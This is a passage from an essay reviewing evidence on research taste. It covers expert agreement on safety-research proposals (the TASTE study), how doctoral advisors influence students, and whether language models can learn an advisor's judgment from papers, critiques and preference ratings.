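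The sceptic's case combines two claims: that reviewers have different lasting preferences, and that their verdicts vary with their moods. A student or a model could learn that a reviewer always prefers ambitious plans to safe ones, but couldn't learn a verdict that depends on his mood that day. Hesselberg and colleagues can rule out differences in reviewers' overall harshness as the main cause of disagreement, since removing them would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. But their data can't separate lasting preferences from passing moods. To do that, a funder would have to give the same reviewer the same application twice, long enough apart for him to forget his first score.

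### The TASTE study

To test models, Baig and colleagues needed judgments that experts agreed on. They started with 93 proposals that full-time safety researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, worked out questions that could have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to those questions. After several rounds of selection, Baig and colleagues had 45 questions with three proposals each, 135 in total.

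Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone on a batch of five questions, discussed the batch with a partner for an hour, and then revised the scores.

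The other two researchers assigned to each question formed a separate pair. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that other pair's preferences. Hesselberg and colleagues raise the concern that people on panels may agree after a discussion only because one of them gave way. Baig and colleagues' measure guards against this, because giving way to a partner wouldn't make a researcher agree with the other pair.

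| Preferences compared | Agreement with held-out researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% |

Agreement rose clearly above chance only when the researchers had discussed the proposals and were also strongly confident, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. With so few, the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 points either way. Discussion may still have done more than cancel out individual errors, because averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%. For comparison, independent reviewers rank two papers the same way 61.0% of the time, according to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026).

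For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the two scores in a pair to differ by at least two points, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs. Many pairs combined proposals written for different questions, so often no held-out researcher had scored both. They therefore took a score for each proposal from the held-out researchers, sometimes from two different people, and checked which was higher. This gave the 77% figure. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

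These figures show that experts can agree about clear cases, but an advisor has to judge the difficult ones too. The benchmark also depends heavily on a few people. One researcher supplied the reference answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and three researchers supplied 79 between them.

The recorded discussions give a better idea of what the researchers disagreed about. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

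| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work elsewhere | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

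If this sorting is roughly right, only about a fifth of the disagreements were matters of preference. Clearer text, closer reading or better knowledge of the literature might have settled about a third. The largest group was conflicting predictions, where experiments could show which researcher was right. This is a problem for the sceptic, since experiments can't show a private preference to be right or wrong.

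### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. Together, the models did about as well as guessing. The newest model came out in July 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

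There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing, since its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it improved by a similar amount when it had to score each proposal separately. Part of the models' difficulty had little to do with taste. When both proposals answered the same question, the models tended to favour the more direct answer, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models worked alone.

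Baig and colleagues then added the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on other proposals to the prompt. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, while Fable 5 went from 60% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. With only 92 pairs, most of these changes could be due to chance. The models' written explanations, which are more informative, often relied on simple patterns such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, much as a student might pick up her advisor's topics without his judgment.

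### Combining weak judges

Low agreement doesn't show that there is no common standard. Suppose that one of two ideas really is better, and that each judge independently picks it 55% of the time. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$$

A majority of 101 of these judges would be right about 84% of the time, even though comparing the judges in pairs would suggest that they were guessing. The table shows how quickly the majority's accuracy rises as the individual judges improve, assuming each of the two ideas is equally likely to be the better one.

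| Each judge is right | Two judges agree | Kappa | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 65% | 98% |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 78% | Over 99.9% |

The kappa in the last row is close to the average Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers, so their result is compatible with reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. An advisor who was right that often would be well worth listening to.

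It is also compatible with reviewers who agree for bad reasons. But experts do have something in common, as the correlation of 0.55 between the NeurIPS committees shows. If they didn't, pooling their opinions would not help, and two large panels would agree no more often than two individuals. If each judge were instead right 55% of the time, two separate panels of 101 would agree on 74% of pairs.

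But what the judges share may be a bias. Suppose that on 60% of pairs the better idea is also the more fashionable one, and each judge picks it 65% of the time. On the other 40%, the worse idea is more fashionable, and each judge is right only 40% of the time. Each judge is still right 55% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 judges is now right only about 61% of the time, because it gets nearly all of the second group wrong. Adding more judges would bring this down towards 60%.

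In this example, two judges agree 53.5% of the time, more often than the independent judges did. Two panels of 101 judges would agree on about 98% of pairs. A shared bias therefore makes the judges look more reliable while making their majority less accurate. Cortes and Lawrence give a simpler case, in which two committees that accepted papers for having many references would agree but wouldn't be choosing the right papers.

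Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right, because models that learned from similar text may make similar mistakes. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models reach more consistent decisions on papers than human committees do. The models that Gong and colleagues trained on journal tiers agreed with one another (kappas between 0.50 and 0.60) far more than the experts did.

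### One school or a whole field

An advisor's taste could also be real even if most of his field doesn't share it. In a field with ten equal-sized schools of thought, members of the same school might agree on 90% of pairs, and members of different schools on only 50%, the rate expected by chance. Two researchers picked at random from the field would then agree 54% of the time. A survey would find almost no common standard, even though every school had a strong one that it could be passing on to its students.

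This fits Polanyi's picture of local research traditions, but the available studies don't test it directly. The researchers in the TASTE study came from a fellowship programme and a research centre in the same field. Before discussion they agreed barely more often than chance, so belonging to the same broad community was evidently not enough to produce agreement. But they hadn't all trained under one advisor, so the result doesn't show how far an advisor's own students would agree.

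An advisor can pass on taste that few other experts share, as long as his judgments are consistent enough for a learner to find the pattern in them and apply it to new cases. The pattern is worth learning if his choices turn out well, whether or not his colleagues would have made them. An advisor who can see promise in ideas that others dismiss is especially valuable, because nobody else will pursue them.

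The sceptic can reply that many researchers with bad judgment also disagree with their field, and that only a long record of results can distinguish them from those with good judgment. Suppose an advisor picks the better of two projects 60% of the time, and the better one can always be identified afterwards. A standard statistical test would need about 150 of his choices to have an 80% chance of showing that he does better than a coin toss. If he were right 70% of the time, it would need almost 40. An agent running short experiments could build such a record in weeks, but an advisor who sees a few results a year would need a decade or more. A student choosing an advisor rarely has that much evidence, and neither does a developer deciding whose judgments to train a model on.

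## Do advisors improve their students' judgment or choose students who already have it?

Comparing an AI system with a doctoral student is useful only if doctoral students learn research taste from their advisors. Good laboratories produce good researchers, but they would do so even if they taught nothing and simply admitted the best applicants.

Many scientists believe that research has to be learned from somebody. In a Web of Stories interview, one scientist compares it to a medieval craft learned from a master, not from books, but can't explain what the craft consists of, saying "I don't know the recipe". The scientist doubts that so many laureates have worked with earlier laureates by coincidence.

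It probably isn't a coincidence that many laureates trained under eminent scientists, but it needn't be the result of teaching. A laureate can't know how she would have chosen problems if she had trained somewhere else, and studies of laureates leave out their masters' other students, who achieved little. In *Scientific Elite*, the sociologist Zuckerman traced the careers of American Nobel laureates in science who won between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. She found that their advantages accumulated over their careers. A student who enters a famous laboratory because she is promising gets better colleagues and hears about new results sooner, which soon makes her look even more promising.

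### What selection can do without teaching

Suppose half of a star advisor's students are promising, compared with a tenth of students elsewhere. Promising students succeed 40% of the time and the others 10% of the time, whoever advises them. The success rates are then

$$\text{star: } 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

$$\text{elsewhere: } 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.13$$

The star's students do 1.9 times as well, although the star has taught them nothing.

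Selection can produce an even larger gap in rare honours, because promising students may be many times as likely as others to win them. If 2% of promising students and 0.1% of the others eventually win a major prize, 1.05% of the star's students will win one, compared with 0.29% of students elsewhere. The star's students are 3.6 times as likely to win, again without any effect from teaching.

### Academic family trees

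Several teams have looked for the advisor's influence in academic family trees, which record who supervised whom. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online database that covered 114,666 mathematicians going back to 1637. They analysed the 7,259 who graduated between 1900 and 1960, whose records were the most reliable, and counted how many students each went on to train. The count doesn't measure taste, but it was higher for mathematicians who published more and much higher for members of the US National Academy of Sciences.

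Malmgren and colleagues compared the real family tree of mathematicians and their advisors with random ones, in which every mathematician kept the same graduation year and number of students but could have a different advisor. Students whose advisors trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than in the random trees. When advisors trained ten or more, students from the first third of the advisor's career trained 29% more people than in the random trees, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer.

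If students absorbed their advisor's judgment, and that judgment improved with experience, the students trained late in an advisor's career should have done best. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that these advisors may have devoted less to each student as their careers went on. They also suggest a selection effect, in which students who wanted to train many people themselves may have sought out such advisors early.

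The advisor's age matters differently in other fields. In *Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) found that computer science students did best with advisors who had been publishing for 10 to 27 years. Highly ranked advisors also tended to have highly ranked students. But Liu and colleagues did not control for selection, and papers that an advisor and student write together can raise the rank of both.

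Students with more than one supervisor also tend to be more successful. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, analysed 95,502 scientists from a later version of the mathematics database who earned their doctorates between 1945 and 2000. Each extra supervisor was associated with 27.5% lower odds of never training a student. Among those who reached a position to train others, each extra supervisor was associated with about 29% more students.

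Wuestman and colleagues acknowledge that able students may attract more supervisors. They think this bias is small because they adjusted for how many students the supervisors had trained. But that number measures the supervisors' success, not the student's ability.

They also asked whether it helps to have two supervisors from different backgrounds. They measured the difference by the number of steps $d$ between the two supervisors in the family tree:

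$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

If one supervisor trained the other, $d$ is 1 and $D$ is 0. If they had the same advisor, $d$ is 2 and $D$ is 0.5, and if they have no known academic ancestor in common, $D$ is 1. Raising $D$ from 0 to 1 increased the expected number of students by 7% for scientists in a position to train them, but also raised the odds of training nobody by about 14%. Wuestman and colleagues call a diverse pair of supervisors a high-risk, high-gain strategy, because unrelated ideas are hard to combine but occasionally produce something new.

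In the life sciences, having mentors who differ from each other seems to help more consistently. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers, most of them neuroscientists, who had one mentor during the doctorate and another during a postdoc (a temporary research post after the doctorate). It compared the wording of the researchers' abstracts with that of their mentors' abstracts, leaving out papers they wrote together. Researchers were more likely to train others themselves if their work resembled both mentors' work and the two mentors' work differed. For example, a neuroscientist might learn to record from single cells in one laboratory and to model behaviour in another, then use the recordings to test the models.

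This comes closer to taste than the number of students does, because the trainee has to decide which of each mentor's ideas are worth combining. But when Liénard and colleagues put all the factors into one statistical model, resemblance to the doctoral mentor no longer improved its predictions. The postdoctoral mentor generally mattered more. The trainee's odds of staying in academic research rose by 8.9% for each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade.

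Liénard and colleagues tested two ways selection could explain their results. Successful trainees might have moved from a less prolific mentor to a more prolific one, or into a more thriving subfield, but neither kind of move predicted success. The researchers did not test the simpler possibility that people who can master two different specialties were more able from the start.

### Comparing students who look alike

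Researchers can reduce selection effects by comparing students who had similar records. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, did this for scientists who had trained in large and small research groups. Because hardly any two students have exactly the same record, they divided each characteristic, such as the advisor's citations or the student's early papers, into a few bands. They then matched students from large groups with students from small groups who fell into the same band on every characteristic, and discarded anyone without a match.

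Matching students on their records controls for promise only as far as those records reveal it. In this version of the earlier example, the star advisor still teaches nothing, and researchers can't see which students are promising but do know which ones published an early paper. The table compares only students who did.

| Promising students with an early paper | Other students with an early paper | Success of the star's students | Success elsewhere | Ratio |
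|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 33% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 5% | 38% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |

In the first row, an early paper is a fairly good sign of promise, but matching students on it reduces the star's apparent advantage only from 1.9 to 1.8. The star's students who have an early paper are still much more likely to be promising than students elsewhere who have one.

Matching can also hide the effect of real teaching. Xing and colleagues accounted for the papers a student published in the first five years of her career and the papers she wrote with her advisor. Good supervision may increase both. If it does, comparing her only with students who have equally good early records removes part of the effect researchers are looking for.

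A better method is to compare students whom selectors judged similarly. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) describes how the economists Dale and Krueger did this for American colleges. They compared students who were accepted by similar sets of colleges but attended different ones. Admissions staff presumably noticed qualities in these students' applications that don't appear in the data. Dale and Krueger found no evidence that attending a more selective college raised earnings for students in general, though it did for those from disadvantaged families. A similar study of advisors would compare doctoral students who had offers from the same advisors but chose different ones.

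### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) made the most direct argument that advisors pass on something hidden. They studied scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics whose advisors would later win a prize, and matched them with similar scientists whose advisors would not. According to *Mentorship, memory, and honor* (Sun, Delouya and Taussky, 2026), the students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field.

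Because these advisors had not yet won, the prize could not have attracted the students or given them better facilities while they trained. Ma and colleagues compared advisors with similar records, so they inferred that the future winners passed on tacit knowledge that those records didn't show. They also found that the most successful students worked on different topics from their advisors, which counts against the idea that these students succeeded just because they inherited a good topic.

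This is the right kind of evidence for the transmission of taste, but selection could still explain it. If a future prizewinner had some quality that citation counts didn't capture, the people around her may have noticed it. A perceptive student who had spoken to both advisors could have chosen her years before she won the prize. In the worked example, even moderate sorting of students produced a ratio of 3.6 for a rare honour. Matching should reduce that ratio, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what the matched records missed.

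Prizes are also a poor measure of what a student learned, because they depend partly on whom she knows. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* cites earlier work by Ma, which found that the number of prizes has grown while the winners increasingly come from a small network of elite scientists and their students. An advisor who wins a prize ten years after supervising a student can still nominate her for a later one.

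### The students who leave

Dropout can also look like good training in studies of successful researchers. In the study of group size, Xing and colleagues examined 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They counted a student as surviving in academia if she trained at least one student within 25 years. In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for students from large groups than for students from small groups. But the survivors from large groups trained more students and received more citations per year than those from small groups.

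Large groups might give better training to the people who stay, or they might just lose more of their weaker students. Suppose two groups of 100 students start with the same distribution of ability, and neither group teaches them anything. The weakest 40 leave the first group and the weakest 60 leave the second. The students who remain in the first group were on average at the 70th percentile of ability when they arrived, and those in the second were at the 80th. The second group would look like the better place to train.

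Xing and colleagues think the advisor's attention explains much of the difference. In large groups, the students who survived had written more papers with their advisor than those who dropped out, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. The survivors in large groups may have learned more from the extra attention, or busy advisors may have given their time to the students who already looked best, whom an advisor with good taste would be especially quick to spot.

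A high dropout rate with strong performance among those who remain also fits Miton and DeDeo's simulation. All the simulated learners were equally able, but unspoken teaching left a few far behind while the rest came close to perfect. Dropout rates alone can't show whether people left because they failed to learn in this way or because of ordinary competition for jobs.

### The expelled professors

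Waldinger's own study avoids much of the selection problem because the quality of teaching changed for reasons unrelated to the students. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years, 41 of the 224 mathematics professors at German universities had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, including Richard Courant, while departments such as Munich and Hamburg lost nobody.

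The dismissed professors made up 18% of the total but had produced 47% of the work, measured by citations to articles in leading journals. Most of them soon left Germany, so they could hardly keep supervising their students unofficially. Aachen lost three of its seven professors, but its average faculty quality rose because the remaining four had stronger records.

Waldinger followed all 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from these universities between 1923 and 1938. In simplified form, he compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at unaffected departments:

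$$\text{effect} = (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

$L$ is the success rate at departments that lost faculty, and $U$ is the rate at unaffected departments. If the share of students publishing their dissertation in a top journal fell from 30% to 16% in the first group and from 20% to 18% in the second, the effect would be −14 − (−2) = −12 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that happened to all departments at once, such as the Depression or national limits on student numbers. Waldinger then related the fall in students' results to the fall in faculty quality.

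The table gives his estimates for an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality, a measure of how much departments typically differed.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 29.9% | 16 percentage points |
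| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

Each of these effects is more than half the size of the corresponding average, which suggests that training makes a difference even among already highly selected students.

Some selection may remain because students often changed universities, so after 1933 the strongest might have avoided Göttingen or left it. This is less of a concern than it would be with new applicants, because even the students who graduated in 1938 had started university in 1930 on average. Persecution could also have harmed Jewish students' careers, but excluding these students from the analysis did not change the results.

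The figures measure the average quality of a department, not the effect of a single advisor. But Waldinger also found that the dismissals most harmed the careers of students whose own supervisors had been highly cited, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010).

### What else an advisor provides

The students at Göttingen lost more than the chance to learn taste, because a good advisor also provides technique, money, reputation and contacts. Any of these could improve a career without changing how a student chooses problems, and most would be useless to an AI system. If a student succeeds because her advisor calls a colleague about a job, her success didn't come from judgment that a model could copy.

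Money probably explains little of Waldinger's result, since mathematicians need hardly any equipment. His companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local faculty did not affect how much established professors produced. If strong departments helped students mainly through better libraries and lighter teaching duties, professors should have benefited too.

Contacts can explain the same finding equally well, which makes it harder to conclude that only taste matters. Professors already have colleagues elsewhere, and the companion study found that good co-authors made them much more productive. Students depend on the people in their own department for introductions. In *Legendary Labs* (Burke, 2008), the Nobel laureate Phil Sharp recalls that his doctoral advisor told other scientists about his work and sent him to meetings. This made it easier for Sharp to find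 a good position, regardless of what his advisor taught him.

An advisor's reputation can also improve a student's record directly. In a separate article based on her interviews, Zuckerman found that laureates practised "noblesse oblige" when arranging authorship with collaborators. A junior scientist can therefore start her career with more credit than a less eminent co-author would have given her. Hiring committees may take this credit as a sign of good judgment, and so may researchers who match students by their early papers.

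Technique is easier to mistake for taste because it also stays with the student after she leaves. Giuseppe Levi, an anatomist in Turin, trained three future Nobel laureates: Rita Levi-Montalcini, Salvador Luria and Renato Dulbecco. He taught them to grow and examine nerve tissue, and insisted on careful work. Sun and colleagues describe how Levi-Montalcini kept using these methods in secret after Italy's racial laws forced her out of the university in 1938. The methods later helped her discover nerve growth factor. Levi clearly taught her the methods, but that doesn't explain how she knew which question to use them on.

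A student can also benefit from an advisor's taste without learning it. If the project the advisor picked in the opening example leads to an excellent dissertation, the advisor deserves the credit for choosing it. Waldinger's result for publication in top journals could reflect this, since students who lost a good advisor may have had to settle for a worse problem. The result for lifetime citations is more informative because it covers papers published up to 30 years after the doctorate. By then, most students must have been choosing their own problems, though an early success can still bring better jobs and more citations decades later.

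### When students move away from their advisor's topics

Taste should help students on questions their advisors never worked on, after the advisors' money and introductions have stopped making much difference. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) looked at how far students moved from their advisors' topics and how well they did afterwards. The study analysed more than 500,000 advisor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, limiting the data to scientists who had published at least 20 papers.

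For each pair, they drew a network of all the papers by either person and linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both. Clusters in this network represent topics. The advisor's main topics are the ones the advisor published on most, and the rest of the advisor's topics are secondary. A topic is new if only the student published on it. The average number of links separating the student's papers from the advisor's measures how far apart their work is.

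Students whose work was moderately distant from their advisor's received more citations than those who stayed very close or moved very far away. Measuring distance by the meaning of the papers instead of their citations produced the same pattern. The students who eventually received more citations than their advisors typically became known early on for work in their advisors' secondary topics, then moved into new ones.

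This result rules out the simple explanation that good advisors have good students mainly because the students inherit a famous line of work. If that were true, students who stayed in the advisor's main topics should have done best. Students instead benefited from staying fairly close to those topics, which suggests that something useful carries over to neighbouring questions. This could be the advisor's sense of which questions are promising.

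It could also be technique, which usually works on neighbouring problems but not on distant ones. Contacts seem to matter too, since students who shared more collaborators with their advisor were cited more. In chemistry and neuroscience, students who kept writing papers with their advisor after the first five years were cited less. Perhaps these students never learned to choose for themselves, or weaker students stay with their advisor longer because they have fewer alternatives.

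The regressions also covered only people with careers of at least 30 years. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out students who tried to become independent early, failed and left research. The moderate distance may therefore be best only for students who were going to stay in research. Their model accounted for only 16% to 20% of the variation in citations, even though it included the advisor's citations, the student's productivity and several other factors.

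### Careers and judgment

Most of this evidence is about careers. Malmgren, Wuestman and Liénard and their colleagues counted trainees, and the work on group size added citations and dropout. An advisor could improve all of these outcomes without improving anyone's judgment. Waldinger comes closest to showing that training causes later success, but he can't identify which part of the training is responsible. The results on topics, from Ma and colleagues and from the independence study, are better evidence that students learn taste, but selection is still a serious possible explanation for them. Together, these studies make it likely that good advisors change what their students achieve and plausible that taste is part of the reason.

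None of these studies observed a student choosing between research ideas. More recent studies of mentoring question participants more closely, but mostly about benefits other than judgment. *Finding the right fit* (Baker, Griendling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 76 pairs of health researchers in a nine-month mentoring programme. At the end, the junior researchers ticked which of nine listed benefits they had gained. The most common answers were a new funding opportunity (36 people), a new collaborator (31), a new resource (30) and a new network (28). None of the nine was about becoming better at judging ideas.

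Baker and colleagues also tested whether junior researchers benefited from having a mentor who felt able to teach the skills they wanted. Those who had such a mentor did not report significantly greater gains or produce significantly more, though 76 pairs are too few to detect a modest effect. Nine months is also a short time to learn taste, because researchers rarely find out whether a choice was good.

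Researchers with several mentors may get different benefits from each. In *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026) asked researchers with early-career awards from the US National Institutes of Health what they had gained from each of their mentors. Mentors who helped with research were associated with publications and grants, while career benefits and personal support came more often from coaches, sponsors and people who made introductions. This helps separate research help from contacts, but a mentor can help someone win a grant either by improving her judgment or by rewriting her proposal.

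A direct test would need to record students' judgment before the outcome was known. Researchers could show new doctoral students pairs of real project plans from outside their advisor's specialty, ask which would turn out better, and repeat this with new pairs three years later. They would also need to test students who had received offers from the same advisors but gone elsewhere, since three years of research might improve anyone's answers.

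## Can a model learn from one advisor's examples, critiques and ratings?

Researchers can train copies of one model on different advisors' judgments and give every copy the same test. This avoids the selection effect that complicates studies of doctoral students, where the same student can't be sent to two advisors to compare the results. Researchers still have to choose what to train on, because an advisor's finished papers, verdicts, criticisms and occasional records of whole discussions each preserve a different part of the advisor's judgment.

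### What each kind of teaching conveys

Suppose a student wants to know whether free school breakfasts improve test scores, and plans to compare schools that serve them with schools that don't. She and her advisor talk for an hour and change the plan. The state pays for breakfast only in schools above a certain poverty rate, so she will compare schools just above that cutoff with schools just below it. These schools should otherwise be very similar, so a gap in their scores would probably come from the breakfasts.

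Two years later she publishes the study. The paper describes the cutoff and the results but not her first plan. A model trained on the paper learns that this was a good way to study breakfasts, but gets no example of the advisor turning anything down.

A preference record would contain both plans and mark the second as preferred. This adds back the rejected plan but not the reason for the choice. The advisor may have liked the cutoff, the free data or the clearer writing. A model can learn which only from more comparisons, such as one between a badly written plan with a cutoff and a well-written plan without one.

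A one-sentence critique can give a reason for an advisor's rejection of a student's plan. Suppose he writes to her that schools serving breakfast differ from other schools in many ways. A model that already knows some statistics could apply the same objection to a plan about school libraries or class sizes. But this may not be why he rejected her plan. He may have disliked it within seconds and found a respectable fault afterwards. If he would forgive the same fault in a plan on a topic he liked, a model trained on his critique would wrongly predict that he would reject that plan.

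*Developing taste*, an essay by a research supervisor, cites the novelist Neil Gaiman's rule that people are almost always right when they say something is wrong, but almost always wrong when they say exactly what is wrong and how to fix it. It also cites research in which students checking AI-written solutions often noticed an error but rarely worked out the correct principle. A developer could test the advisor's stated reason by showing him a version of the first plan in which a lottery decides which schools serve breakfast. If he still dislikes it, his objection was about something else.

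A full trace of the meeting might show what changed the advisor's mind. He begins by saying that people have already studied school breakfasts too much. He becomes interested when the student mentions the state's cutoff, which he hadn't heard of. He asks how many schools are close to it, and the student says 40. He says that is too few, then remembers that a neighbouring state has the same rule. The critique he wrote that evening contains none of this. But a trace also includes misunderstandings and remarks that made no difference, so the model has to work out which parts mattered.

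*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for training models on written feedback, arranges them along a "compression spectrum", from those that keep whole critiques to those that reduce them to a single number. Some early methods used a critique to get a better draft, then trained the model on that draft alone (in this example, the cutoff plan). Later ones also kept the critique in the training example, so the model could learn how a particular objection leads to a particular change.

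Even a full trace shows the advisor correcting someone other than the model. In *Developing taste*, the learner imitates the advisor's standard as well as she can, uses her version to produce or judge something, and checks the result with him to see how close she came. She can repeat this cycle faster by judging dozens of other people's ideas than by carrying out her own. The essay offers this as a hypothesis, but if it is right, a model could learn a good deal from verdicts alone, as long as the advisor keeps responding to its guesses.

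### From preferences to scores

To train a reward model on preferences, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives each plan a score $r$, and the probability that the advisor prefers plan $A$ to plan $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the model scores the cutoff plan at 2 and the first plan at 1, it assigns a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, to the advisor choosing the cutoff plan. Training then penalises the model by $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it assigned to the choice he made. The penalty is 0.31 if he chooses the cutoff plan and 1.31 if he chooses the first plan. The gradient of the penalty with respect to each score has size $1 - P$, which is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

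The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of −8 and −9 would give the same 73%. A model trained this way can rank the two breakfast plans, but it can't learn from the comparison that the advisor would rather the student dropped breakfasts.

A comparison also gives the model very little information. Like a pass-or-fail experiment, it provides at most one bit, and only 0.84 bits on average if the model already expects one answer with 73% probability. Ranking 100 ideas takes about 525 bits, so the advisor would have to make at least 525 comparisons. If his mood that day makes one verdict in five go against his lasting preference, each comparison provides at most 0.28 bits about that preference, and he would need nearly 1,900 comparisons.

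A language model can manage with fewer because it doesn't have to learn idea by idea. If it discovers that the advisor likes cutoffs, it can apply this to plans he has never seen. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that scores alone can teach simple preferences like this. The "advisor" in the paper is a small model that writes instructions for a larger one. In one task, the larger model wrote media reviews for five named users, each with a preference that neither model was told about. The small model learned only from a score for each finished review, using 450 training prompts, or 90 per user. Across this and two similar tasks, the trained system earned 85% to 100% of the available reward, compared with 40% to 60% for methods that search for one fixed prompt.

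So a model can learn one person's preferences from ratings. But each of these users had fixed preferences about writing, while an advisor's preference for a project depends on what the field already knows and on facts such as the number of schools near a cutoff.

### Showing models one advisor's papers

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) gave models examples of work by James Snyder, one of Hall's former advisors and a frequent co-author. Snyder is a political economist known for his research on American politics. Their test, SnyderBench, covers 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Together, the models produced more than 260 usable proposals.

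AI graders and doctoral candidates in American politics then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Snyder, without knowing which was which. Hall and Myers chose human graders who didn't know his work well. For each pair, the graders decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

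Almost all the models released since January 2026 do better than Snyder on design. Almost every earlier model did worse, and GPT-4's designs beat his only 9% of the time. The early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, a comparison with the same fault as the student's first breakfast plan. The newer ones look for natural experiments, in which something like the state's cutoff separates otherwise similar cases.

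The models' questions mostly still lose to Snyder's, but this result is hard to interpret because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful concept. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a human asked it, but that doesn't fit their experiment well, since the graders didn't know who had asked which question. If the human graders had been choosing at random, the models would have won about half the time. Either the human graders shared a weak preference, or the AI graders account for much of the gap.

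The comparison is also uneven. Snyder was represented by highly cited papers from a long career, while the models' entries included their ordinary attempts. On the other hand, Snyder had to find data that existed. The graders judged how convincing a design would be, so a model could do well by proposing a natural experiment that nobody could find.

SnyderBench measures how good the models' proposals are, not how much the models learned from Snyder. A model could outscore him without using his examples. Every model read the same 22 summaries, so the improvement since GPT-4 must come from the models. Newer models may make better use of the examples, but to find out, researchers would need proposals that the same model wrote without the summaries, or after reading summaries of another scholar's papers.

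Examples in a prompt are a weak form of teaching. They leave the model's parameters unchanged, and the examples in SnyderBench included only finished work, not the ideas Snyder had rejected. Many of his papers had also been public for decades, so the models had probably already seen them in pretraining. Baig and colleagues put researchers' scores and comments in the prompt in a test of safety proposals, and also found no consistent improvement.

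### Ratings from thousands of scientists

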